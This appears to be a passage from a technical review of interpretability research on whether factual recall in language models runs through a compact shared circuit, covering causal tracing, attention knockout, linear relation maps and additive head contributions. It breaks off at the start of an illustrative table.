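# Whether factual recall across many facts has a compact circuit

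## Factual recall and what a compact circuit for it would be

In research on language models, factual recall means completing a prompt that names a subject and a relation with the correct attribute, using only information stored in the model's weights. In the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the subject is Michael Jordan, the relation is playing a sport, and the attribute is basketball. If the prompt already contains the answer, the task is different, because the model can copy the answer from the text. Models learn facts through training, so researchers have to work out afterwards where a fact is stored and how the model retrieves it. They have had some success with single facts. It is harder to determine whether one mechanism, small enough for a person to write down, recalls many facts.

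### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (here Michael, Jordan, plays, the, sport, of), and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer of the model adds something to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update of the vector h at position i in layer l as

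h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where a comes from the layer's attention heads and m from its MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron).

An attention head moves information between positions. It gives a weight to the current position and each earlier one, then adds a transformed, weighted mix of their vectors to the current vector. An MLP layer works on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a memory of keys and values, in which each neuron compares the incoming vector with its own pattern (the key) and adds more of a fixed output vector (the value) the better the two match. The model converts the final vector at the last position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the components only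 add to the stream, the logit for "basketball" is a sum of contributions, one from each component that wrote to the last position.

Information flows only forwards through the text, so at "Michael" the model cannot yet have any information about Jordan the basketball player. Both names are first available at "Jordan". *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised account in which attention heads move information between tokens, and MLP layers at "Jordan" combine the two names into one feature and then add associated facts, such as "plays basketball" or "Chicago Bulls player". The model predicts the sport at "of", four positions later, so attention heads in later layers have to carry the sport there before the logit for "basketball" can rise.

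### Circuits and the tools for finding them

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) defines it more strictly as the smallest subset that is faithful, meaning that the behaviour survives when researchers replace all activity outside the subset with activity from a different prompt. In practice, faithfulness rises quickly as researchers add connections to a circuit, but it becomes complete only after they have added many minor ones, so they usually settle for slightly less than complete faithfulness.

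A circuit's size also limits how thoroughly researchers can check it. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) notes that a circuit with 13 connections has 8,192 subsets and 78 pairs, so a researcher can test all of them to see whether any part is superfluous or whether two parts depend on each other. A circuit with 400 connections has 2^400 subsets, which is too many to test exhaustively.

The evidence for a circuit comes mostly from two kinds of intervention. Ablation removes a component's output, for instance by setting it to zero or to an average over many prompts, and measures how much the answer changes. Patching replaces the output with the one the same component produced on another prompt. If inserting an MLP layer's output from the Michael Jordan prompt into a run about Babe Ruth flips the answer from baseball to basketball, that output carried something that determines the sport. Both methods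 can mislead. Zeros and random noise may push a model into states it never enters on real text. Ferrando and colleagues also describe self-repair, where later components compensate for a missing one, so an important component looks dispensable.

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal vectors, such as an athlete's sport from the vector at "Jordan". If the probe works on names it wasn't trained on, the information is present in a simple form, but the model may not use it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a probe alone finds what is decodable, and that it becomes evidence about mechanism only once someone intervenes on the direction it found.

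Superposition means storing more features than there are neurons or dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. A model can use each of these directions for a different feature, though the features then interfere slightly with one another. This works well when each feature is rarely active. Ferrando and colleagues mention a small model in which 512 neurons encoded tens of thousands of features. With superposition, each neuron serves several unrelated purposes, so researchers can learn little from its activity alone. Facts are an obvious candidate for superposition because there are a great many of them and any one prompt involves very few.

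### How researchers first located single facts

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, set the pattern for later work. They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by present standards. They took 1,000 factual prompts that the model completed correctly and ran each in three ways. In the clean run, they gave the model the original prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and recorded every internal vector. In the corrupted run, they added enough random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens to mostly prevent the model from identifying the subject. In the third run, they kept the noise but restored one clean vector, at one position and one layer, and let the model compute everything after it as usual. Repeating this at every position and layer produces a map of where restoring a single clean vector helps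 to recover the answer.

On clean prompts, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0%. The noise cut this to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single vector at layer 15 on the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half. This early peak in recovery was the new finding. Recovery also peaked in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, because the model reads out its answer there.

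Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention separately. At the early site, the MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Restoring the output of a single MLP layer had almost no effect, so these figures come from restoring runs of ten layers at a time, which matters for how compact the site is. In a further test, they inserted a clean vector at the subject's last token while keeping the MLP layers above it frozen in their corrupted state. Inserting the vector at the lowest layers then no longer recovered the answer, but inserting it at higher layers still did. So the answer depended on the computation in the MLP layers in between.

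The pattern has held up fairly well. Meng and colleagues found it in models of up to 20 billion parameters, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same early MLP site in four newer models, two of which fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right. The pattern is less clear in Qwen models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) attributes much of the causal effect in these models to early attention layers, while the 2026 paper reports that early attention in Qwen contributes, but less than the MLP site.

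Individual facts also differ from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was the first, "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the word "Electric" hardly mattered. The wording of a prompt can also change which layer the trace points to. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), three prompts about the Eiffel Tower all had the answer Paris, but the trace pointed to layer 16 for the prompt with "is in the middle of", layer 12 for the one that asked for the city, and layer 20 for the one that called the tower the most iconic structure.

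Meng and colleagues proposed a mechanism based on their traces. In this mechanism, each middle MLP layer receives a vector that encodes the subject and outputs stored properties of it, these outputs add up, and attention in high layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. Meng (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Memory in Large Transformer Language Models*, stated the strong form of the claim, calling recall a "sparse, localizable computation" in the MLP weights. Part of the evidence was that edits to single facts succeeded, but Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, recount later work which found that the traced layer is a poor guide to the best layer to edit.

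### Why a common site is not yet a common mechanism

Causal tracing tests each fact separately and then averages the results. If the traces for Michael Jordan and the Space Needle both peak at layer 15, the vector there holds enough information about each subject to restore the answer. But the traces don't show which neurons put the information there, and the two facts might rely on entirely different ones. An MLP layer in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, so a run of ten layers has 64,000, enough for thousands of facts to use different neurons at the same site. Facts may also differ in where their traces peak. When Meng and colleagues picked the best run of MLP layers for each prompt, the probability of the right answer rose to 23.6% on average, close to the clean level, compared with 15.0% at the best fixed site. Some of that gap comes from choosing the best run after seeing the results, but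 it still suggests that the peaks vary between facts. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that changing a behaviour by an intervention is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it.

A compact circuit for factual recall would have to use few components, be the same for many facts, and have a description shorter than a list of those facts. A mechanism can meet one of these requirements and fail another, as a toy lookup table shows, though people often treat them as the same.

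Take four athletes: Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who played basketball, and Babe Ruth and George Brett, who played baseball. Give each name a key vector k and each sport a value vector v. Kowshik and Feucht explain an old construction, the linear associative memory, that stores all four pairs in one matrix:

M = v(basketball) k(Jordan)ᵀ + v(basketball) k(Duncan)ᵀ + v(baseball) k(Ruth)ᵀ + v(baseball) k(Brett)ᵀ

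If the keys have length one and are perpendicular to each other, multiplying M by Jordan's key cancels every term except Jordan's and leaves v(basketball). The other three names work the same way.

This table passes the tests of size and sharing because it uses a single component and every fact goes through the same multiplication. It fails the test of description because, although the instruction "multiply the key by M" is short, M is itself a list of the facts, with one term per athlete. A fifth athlete would need a fifth term, which can't be predicted from the first four. For 1,000 athletes spread evenly over three sports, the list takes about 1,585 bits. If the sports follow no rule, no encoding can use fewer bits on average.

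Suppose the matrix is replaced with one neuron per athlete, which fires for that athlete's name and writes the sport. Each neuron is easy to explain, and any single prompt needs only one. But Jordan's neuron does nothing for Ruth, so the mechanism is not shared across athletes. A thousand athletes take a thousand neurons, so the full description is easy to read but again as long as the list.

A rule would pass all three. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind gives the example of English plurals, where adding "s" covers most nouns and only exceptions such as "child" need memorising. The same team notes that a network can always be described exactly if its set of inputs is finite. The description can simply list each neuron's output for every name (3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge, and so on) and say that the network adds up these tables. A correct description therefore shows little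 by itself, and the test has to require one that is shorter than the list.

In real models, keys need not be perpendicular. If they are not, a matrix can hold more pairs than it has dimensions, with some error. Multiplying by Jordan's key then returns basketball plus small leftovers from other athletes. This is another case of superposition. The facts all pass through the same component, but nobody can identify the part of it that belongs to Jordan. Whether facts "use the same parts" therefore depends on whether one counts layers, neurons or directions.

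### Looking up a person and extracting an attribute

The tests may also give different results for the two parts of the task, lookup and attribute extraction. Lookup turns the tokens of a name into the facts the model has stored about the named subject. It is a step within subject enrichment, which adds many attributes to the vector at the subject's last token. Attribute extraction then reads out the one attribute needed to complete the prompt and moves it to the position where the model predicts the answer. Compared with the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, "Michael Jordan was born in the city of" needs the same lookup but a different extraction, while "Babe Ruth plays the sport of" needs a different lookup but the same extraction.

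Extraction can be compact if "plays basketball" is the same direction in the vectors for Jordan, Duncan and every other basketball player, because one attention head that copies this direction to the end of the prompt then works for all of them. Lookup has no similarly obvious way to be compact. Nothing in the tokens "Tim" and "Duncan" implies basketball, so the weights have to store the connection separately for each person.

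The two sites in the causal traces, early MLP layers and late attention, roughly match this division. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) followed the flow of information in more detail and became one basis for the three-step account of recall. However, enrichment and extraction do not always happen at the same token positions. According to *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), when the relation comes after the subject, both can also take place at the relation's tokens and at the end of the prompt. Similarly, the 2025 comparison across architectures found that for single-token subjects, more of the causal effect fell on the token right after the name.

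Most of the disagreement about compactness concerns lookup, the step from a name to the person it refers to. One can describe how attributes travel to the end of the prompt, whether by one procedure or by several whose effects add up, without explaining this step. Some researchers who studied lookup found a hard-to-describe computation spread over thousands of neurons, while others report single neurons that each give access to a whole entity.

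## The view that one three-step procedure recalls every fact

The main evidence for a general mechanism comes from Geva and colleagues, who followed information through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They describe recall in three steps. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", early MLP layers first add information about Jordan to the vector at "Jordan". Information about the relation then reaches the last position, "of". Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract "basketball" from that vector. The same steps would also recall Babe Ruth's sport or the city of the Space Needle, so if the description is right, researchers need to work out the procedure only once. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, still present a version of it, with some later refinements, as the canonical picture.

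### The evidence for each step

Geva and colleagues took their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of facts that Meng and colleagues built for their 2022 paper. They kept only the prompts that each model completed correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J.

They first tested at which layers information reaches the last position. Since only attention moves information between positions, they blocked it selectively, a method they call attention knockout. Setting a head's attention score for a token to minus infinity makes that token's weight zero, so the last position receives nothing from the token through that head. They did this for every head in a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J), moved the window up through the model, and recorded how far the probability of the answer fell compared with a run without blocking.

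When the researchers blocked the subject's tokens, the probability fell by up to 60% (from 50% to 20%, for example), with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35–45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. The order was the same in prompts that name the relation before the subject, so word order alone doesn't explain it. The researchers had to block wide windows of layers because information blocked at one layer may already have crossed at the layer before. Knockout therefore shows roughly when each kind of information has to arrive, but not what the information is.

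To see what the subject's vector contains, Geva and colleagues treated it as if it were the model's final vector and converted it into scores for the whole vocabulary. For Joe Montana, the top tokens in GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". For each subject, they also collected the tokens in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, leaving out common words and word fragments. The attributes rate is the share of the vector's 50 top tokens that appear in this collection. At the subject's last token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at other positions. It was much lower for the embeddings of the name's tokens, which are the vectors the model starts from. Even the best token of each name averaged only 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J.

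The measure is loose because any word that appears in text about the subject counts. A high rate shows that the vector encodes many related words, but not that it encodes a particular fact. GPT-2 XL's top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

The researchers then used a second kind of knockout to find the source of the attributes. They zeroed the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in ten consecutive layers and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Removing early MLP layers cut the rate by about 88% on average, while removing attention in the same way cut it by less than 30%. This is the best evidence that early MLP layers do most of the enrichment.

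For the third step, the researchers checked what each attention layer adds to the last position. They converted the layer's output into vocabulary scores and counted an extraction event when the top token matched the model's final prediction. In GPT-2 XL, 68.2% of the prompts had an extraction event in at least one attention layer, and 31.3% had one in an MLP layer. The attention events occurred in the same upper layers where blocking attention to the subject did the most damage. When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the subject, the share of prompts with an attention event dropped to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the rest of the prompt instead had nearly the same effect. When the last position could attend only to itself and the subject's last token, the share was 44.4%, so these two positions hold much, but not all, of what extraction needs.

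The heads can also select an attribute that is not the most prominent word in the subject's vector. In extraction events, the attention output ranked the attribute first, although its average rank in the subject's own vector was about 1,000 out of a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens. Enrichment has to come before this selection. When Geva and colleagues fed the later attention layers a version of the subject's vectors from an early layer, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Doing the same with the other tokens had a weaker effect, which suggests that the relation's tokens need little processing after the early layers.

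Another result blurs the division between lookup and extraction. An attention head applies a fixed transformation to whatever it attends to, and combining this transformation with the embeddings shows which output tokens the head promotes for a given input token. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head had the attribute among its top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL these mappings were spread over 150 heads, and the heads with the most mappings each held hundreds. If a head's weights already link a name to its attribute, the head does some of the lookup itself, and extraction is not just a reading operation that works for any subject. The analysis is only a rough guide to how often this happens, because it uses raw embeddings instead of the enriched vectors that heads receive.

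### One linear map per relation

If extraction is a general operation, it should be possible to write it down for a whole relation at once. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried to do this. Take the relation "plays the instrument". The vector s at the last token of "Miles Davis" passes through many nonlinear layers before the model produces the final vector, F(s), from which it predicts "trumpet". The researchers replaced this whole computation with one matrix and one constant vector. They started from the standard linear approximation around an example subject with vector s₀:

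F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀) − Ws₀

The matrix W is the Jacobian, and each of its entries is the rate at which one number in the output changes with one number in the input. The researchers computed W and b for eight examples of a relation, such as eight musicians and their instruments, and averaged them. They also multiplied W by a constant, β, because the averaged matrix underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another. Without this correction, the map's output stays close to the average output of the examples, so it gives nearly the same answer for every subject.

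The researchers judged each map by its faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's own prediction. Causality is whether the model's computation depends on the directions the map picks out. Probes usually can't show this, because they can detect information the model doesn't use. To test causality, they used the inverse of the map to calculate a change to Miles Davis's vector that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", made the change inside the model, and checked whether it answered "guitar".

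Of 47 relations tested in GPT-J, covering facts, common sense, word forms and social stereotypes, 48% had a map that matched the model for most subjects. For almost all relations the causality score was higher than the faithfulness score, so the maps can often steer an answer even where they can't reproduce every prediction. The maps did much worse when the researchers applied them to the subject's raw embedding, which fits the claim that early layers have to enrich the subject first.

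The enriched vector also keeps its attributes when the prompt pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Hernandez and colleagues repeated a falsehood such as "The capital city of England is Oslo" before asking for the capital. GPT-J's top answer was correct in 2% of these cases, but the map for the relation, applied to the last mention of the subject, recovered the true answer in 54%.

The failures are just as important for the claim that one procedure recalls every fact. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness on that relation at any layer. The relations that failed most clearly had people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model may have too many possible answers to encode linearly at a single layer. Even where a linear map worked, the best layer for reading the subject differed between relations,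 and the researchers chose it separately for each.

Linear structure also appears in more recent models. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) derives from theory that a subject's vector should contain the answer to each relation in a form that a linear probe can read. Its linear probes ranked the right answer first in 53–55% of cases in two Llama models and one Qwen model, compared with 14–18% for always choosing the most common answer. The signal was considerably weaker in the input embeddings than in the middle and late layers.

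The results still depend on the model and the wording of the question. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to reproduce a model's probabilities for each possible answer, which avoids the Jacobian. For questions about the tense of a sentence, the probe matched Llama 3.1's probabilities much more closely than Gemma 2's, and the effect of rephrasing a question on the fit varied. Most of their questions concern properties of sentences, though, so the results are limited evidence about facts that a model has to recall.

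### Whether a few maps can do the work of many

Describing a separate map for each relation takes less space than describing a separate mechanism for each fact, but the maps are still large. In GPT-J, one matrix has about 16.8 million entries, so the matrices for 47 relations have 788 million in total. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested whether the matrices share enough structure to be compressed into far fewer numbers. They trained tensor networks, which here are small shared arrays of numbers that combine with a relation's vector to produce that relation's matrix. Networks with fewer than a million parameters gave more accurate answers than the 47 separate Jacobian maps, which averaged 41% accuracy.

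The comparison behind this apparently very large saving favours the networks, because the researchers trained them on the dataset itself, while the Jacobian method uses eight examples of each relation. A million parameters are enough to memorise many of the dataset's roughly 10,000 facts. Results on subjects outside the training set are more informative, but modest. On an extended set of 79 relations, the networks averaged 42%, against 30% for always guessing the relation's most common answer. They beat that guess on 49 relations and tied on eight.

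To explain the compression, Christ and colleagues applied the map for each relation to the subjects of all the others. Many maps were interchangeable. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait all scored about 65% on one another's subjects, and the occupation map did better on character traits than the character-trait map did. Maps that return a country formed a similar group. The researchers conclude that a map extracts a broad property, such as gender or country, and isn't specific to the relation in the prompt.

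That conclusion supports a compact form of extraction, because a few property readers could then serve many relations. It also limits what a map can explain, because a reader that only returns "country" can't distinguish a person's country of birth from their country of residence. The networks also failed to generalise to new relations unless the training set included a similar one. The exception was arithmetic, where networks trained on relations such as "plus 6" and "times 9" produced maps for unseen operations that were 96% accurate on average. Unlike most relations between people, companies and places, arithmetic relations follow a rule.

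### Which facts the maps cover

How often facts appear in the training text helps to explain why some relations have a good linear map and others don't. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often subjects and their attributes appeared together in the models' training text. The average count for a relation correlated strongly (0.82) with the causality score of its map. Maps became nearly perfect by this score once the average pair had co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. This held early in training as well as at the end. The study didn't vary the frequencies experimentally, so it can't rule out that frequent relations are also easier for some other reason. Still, it suggests that the evidence for linear extraction comes disproportionately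 from well-known facts, while language models also recall many much rarer ones.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, looked at the subject's vector instead. They gave OLMo-3-7B the neutral prompt "X is known for" and used Jacobians from that prompt to list what each subject's vector inclined the model to say. They then checked how high the answer to a specific relation ranked in this list, which was built without using the relation. Across 28 relations, this score predicted the faithfulness of the linear maps fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The map for a country's capital matched the model 87.5% of the time, while the map for a person's father matched it only 7.5% of the time.

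This evidence suggests that a linear map works when the attribute is already prominent in the enriched vector. That fits the three-step account for capitals and sports, but it doesn't explain how a model can sometimes name someone's father when the subject's vector doesn't readily evoke that name. The model might do more of the lookup after combining the subject with the relation. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* cites earlier work that supports this possibility, in which deeper attention and MLP layers store links from the combined subject and relation to the attribute.

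Rohweder and colleagues also found that some of the successes are weaker evidence than they seem. Like the earlier studies, they scored only the first token of an answer. When they asked which university a person attended, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map can match that token without carrying information about where the person studied. Relations with very few possible answers, such as the gender of a name, are easy to match for a similar reason.

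### Tests in other languages and architectures

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are English-centred models with similar designs, so the three steps might reflect that design. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) repeated the main experiments in three multilingual models. Two, XGLM and EuroLLM, generate text from left to right as GPT does. The third, mT5, has one part that encodes the prompt and another that writes the answer.

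Information from the subject reached the last position in the later layers of all three models, much as in GPT-2 XL. The other two steps had weaker support. Causal tracing found the early MLP site in EuroLLM and mT5 but not in XGLM, even for English prompts. Information from the relation's tokens didn't strictly arrive before the subject's. In EuroLLM and mT5, blocking the relation's information caused one drop in early layers and another in late layers. In XGLM and EuroLLM, late MLP layers also did much of the extraction. Fierro and colleagues found that, for most languages, these layers were not merely repeating an answer that attention had already extracted. Attention remained the main extractor for English.

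Their most original experiment supports the general view. They took the vector at the last position of an English prompt such as "France's capital is" and inserted it into a run on a Spanish prompt, "La capital de Alemania es" (Germany's capital is). When they inserted it at the right layers, the models often gave the attribute of the Spanish prompt's subject in English, so the answer here would be "Berlin" and not "Berlín". The inserted vector therefore carried the relation and the language of the answer, but not yet the answer. Since it worked with a subject from a prompt in another language, the enriched subject must be largely independent of language. One enrichment step can then serve many languages, which is a real gain in sharing, but only among versions of the same fact.

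The order of the steps also varies among recent models. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied questions about which continent a country is in. At the end of the question, they separated a direction that distinguishes the requested country from directions that represent the continent. In Qwen 2.5, reversing the country direction changed both the continent information that later layers formed and the answer. Some of the retrieval therefore seems to happen after the country's identity reaches the end of the question, not only at the country's own token. In a related test with two countries in each prompt, the stages partly overlapped in Gemma. In Llama, the researchers found no sustained range of layers in which the direction for the request controlled the answer.

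Popovič and Färber provide some evidence that information about the relation reaches the position before the answer in current models. They trained linear probes on the outputs of individual attention heads at that position, in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The probes chose the correct relation out of five about 90% of the time. When the probes used only what the heads took from the subject's last token, accuracy fell to about 65%, so most of the remaining accuracy has to come from other tokens.

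*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, a 2025 comparison of 17 transformers, complicates the account of enrichment. In Qwen models, zeroing early attention layers at the subject's last token sharply reduced the number of related words in the top tokens, whereas in GPT models, zeroing early MLP layers did so. Another test gave the opposite ranking for Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. After restoring a clean vector, the researchers put corrupted outputs back into the layers that seemed most important. This removed 83.6% of the recovered effect when done to MLP layers, but only 8.3% when done to attention layers. The paper's explanation is that information blocked in one attention layer can take another route.

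A simpler explanation can reconcile the two results. Early attention has to move information about "Michael" to the "Jordan" token before any MLP layer can look up the full name, so zeroing attention may destroy the lookup even if the facts are in the MLP weights. The differences don't follow model families neatly either, since Llama 3.2 3B depended on early attention, as the Qwen models did, while Llama 3.1 8B followed the GPT pattern. With only 100 prompts for each model, some of this variation could be noise.

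The most distant comparison is with Mamba, an architecture that carries a running state from token to token and has no attention heads. One can rewrite Mamba's computation as a table of how strongly each token influences each later one. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) sets entries of this table to zero, which is equivalent to attention knockout. On 672 facts that all the models answered correctly, blocking the subject in the later middle layers lowered the probability of the answer in every model, whether Mamba or transformer. The models differed in where they depended on the relation, which was in very early layers for GPT-2 and in late layers for the Mamba models.

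When Endy and colleagues blocked the last token's influence on itself in the final layers of the first version of Mamba, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They have no explanation for this. The knockout probably pushed the model into an unusual state, so the size of a knockout's effect isn't always a good measure of how much a connection contributes.

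These tests support the late transfer of subject information much better than the rest of the procedure. This transfer appears in every architecture tested this way. The timing of the relation step and the roles of attention and MLP layers vary by model and sometimes by language.

### What the three steps leave unexplained

The account covers where attributes appear, but not how the MLP layers produce them. Like causal tracing, zeroing ten MLP layers at once can't show which neurons a given fact depends on, or what any of them computes from the tokens of a name. The linear maps don't show this either, because they start from a vector that the early layers have already enriched.

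The third step also does not explain every correct prediction. In GPT-2 XL, about 32% of the correct predictions had no extraction event in any attention layer. MLP layers account for some of these, but at least a fifth of all the correct predictions had no extraction event in either kind of layer.

Part of the reason may be that Geva and colleagues count an extraction event only when one layer's output ranks the answer first by itself. Suppose one layer adds 3 to the logit for "Chicago" and 2 to the logit for "basketball", and another adds 3 to "football" and 2 to "basketball". Neither layer ranks "basketball" first, so neither counts as an extraction. But their sum gives "basketball" 4 and the other two words 3 each, so the model answers correctly.

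## The view that recall adds up several separate mechanisms

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, argue that factual recall mostly works through sums of this kind. In their account, when a model recalls Michael Jordan's sport, some attention heads raise the scores of words associated with Jordan, while other heads and the late MLP layers raise the scores of many sports. "Basketball" scores highest because it belongs to both groups, so no single extraction step picks it. In the three-step account, late heads use the relation to select one attribute of the subject, whereas in theirs the relation mostly makes a separate contribution. Chughtai and colleagues accept that early MLP layers enrich the subject first, so they disagree with the three-step account about extraction, not lookup.

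"Summing Up the Facts" mainly studies Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations. One prompt is "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Each prompt comes with two lists of wrong answers. For Kobe Bryant's sport, the first list has other things associated with Bryant (NBA, Lakers, USA) and the second has other sports (tennis, golf, football). These lists made the separate mechanisms visible. Comparing only the logits of "basketball" and "football" would miss any component that raises both equally, and so wouldn't explain why the model answers with a sport at all.

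The dataset is small, and the counts for the ten relations add up to 93, not 106. It consists mostly of famous subjects and answers from clear categories such as sports, countries and cities, because the method needs answers with an unambiguous first token. Some items are factually doubtful. For example, Charles Darwin is a subject for "is a professor at the university of", but he was never a professor. The researchers also counted a prompt as known if the right answer was among the model's ten highest logits. This is lenient for questions about sports, since a model that raises the logits of every popular sport could pass without any information about the athlete. But the right answer usually had the highest logit, so the lenient rule probably matters less than the choice of subjects.

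### Dividing a logit among components and tokens

Direct logit attribution measures how much each component directly raises or lowers the logit of every word in the vocabulary. It multiplies the vector that the component wrote at the last position by the matrix that turns the final vector into logits.

An attention head's output is itself a sum, with one term for each token the head attends to. Chughtai and colleagues use this to divide a head's contribution by source token. For head j in layer l, the contribution that comes from token k is

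c(j, k) = N( A(j, k) · N(h(k, l−1)) · V(j) · O(j) ) · U

Here A(j, k) is the head's attention weight from the last position to token k, and h(k, l−1) is the vector at that token before the layer. V(j) and O(j) are the head's fixed matrices, and U is the matrix that produces logits. N is the model's normalisation step. The researchers treat the outer N as a simple rescaling, so the contributions still add up.

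They then classify each head by where its contribution to the right answer comes from, averaged over all prompts with the same relation. If the subject's tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the relation's tokens, it is a subject head. If the relation's tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the subject's, it is a relation head. All other heads are mixed. Suppose a head adds 0.60 to the logit of the right sport from the athlete's name and 0.04 from "plays the sport of". The ratio is 15, so it is a subject head. If the relation added 0.20 instead, the ratio would be 3 and the head would be mixed. The researchers admit that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary and that the boundary of the mixed class is fuzzy. Heads are also classified separately for each relation, so the same head may fall into different classes for sports and for countries.

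The split shows which token a head read from, but not where the information originally came from. If an earlier head has copied information about Jordan to the word "sport", the split attributes what a later head reads there to the relation's tokens.

### What the heads and MLP layers contribute

Subject heads read attributes from the enriched vector at the subject's last token, often whether or not the prompt asks for them. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still adds substantially to the logit for "basketball". To see what such heads respond to, the researchers applied each head's matrices directly to that vector, as if the head attended only there. L21H9 (head 9 in layer 21) returned "basketball" for Michael Jordan, "soccer" for David Beckham and "tennis" for Roger Federer. It returned nothing clear for Stephen Hawking, and "fight" for the Colosseum.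 L16H20, which later work on athletes relies on, also returned sports. L22H17 picks out basketball but no other sport. L17H2 returned "USA" for Jordan and "England" for Hawking.

These misfires help explain why irrelevant associations appear among the model's top predictions. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the highest logits were for "France", "Belgium" and "Paris", in that order. After "Michael Jordan plays in the league called the", "United States" ranked seventh, ahead of the NFL.

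The relation can still affect a subject head by changing how strongly the head attends to the subject. For example, L17H2 attends to the subject more when the requested attribute is a country or city. The three-step account requires this kind of selection. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of cases, all involving countries, and judged the effect relatively unimportant in their data.

Relation heads attend to words such as "plays the sport of" and raise the scores of many possible answers. For Jordan's sport, the most important relation head raised "games" most, with "soccer" sixth and "basketball" only 31st. These increases hardly changed from one athlete to another. To test the heads' causal role, the researchers patched the outputs of the top five relation heads from a prompt about one subject into a prompt about another. For sports, this didn't reduce performance on average,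 so those heads carried little information specific to the athlete. For countries, it slightly reduced the right answer's lead over the other subject's answer.

Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation. On the Jordan prompt, L22H15 added 0.40 to "basketball" from the name, more than to any other word. From the relation, it added 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball". Together, the two contributions put "basketball" ahead of "games", 1.43 to 1.35, so the sum can correct the ranking even within a single head.

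A mixed head reads some information about the subject from the relation's tokens, because that information has already moved there. When the researchers blocked earlier relation tokens from attending to the subject, the right answer's rank from the relation's tokens fell in 11 of 18 head-prompt combinations, rose in three, and did not change in four. The average fall of 167 places is misleading, because one head on the Taj Mahal prompt accounts for about 95% of it.

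The MLP layers at the last position also raise a broad category of answers. For the Eiffel Tower's country, they most raised the tokens for Niger, Burkina Faso and Georgia. For Michael Jordan's sport, they most raised wrestling, squash and skiing. The right answer gained less than many of the alternatives. The researchers tested only part of what these layers do. They note that for some relations the MLP outputs have an indirect effect that depends on the subject, but they don't explain it.

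### How four wrong rankings can give the right answer

The table below uses invented logits for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to show how the four mechanisms could combine.

| Illustrative contribution | basketball | NBA | games | tennis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
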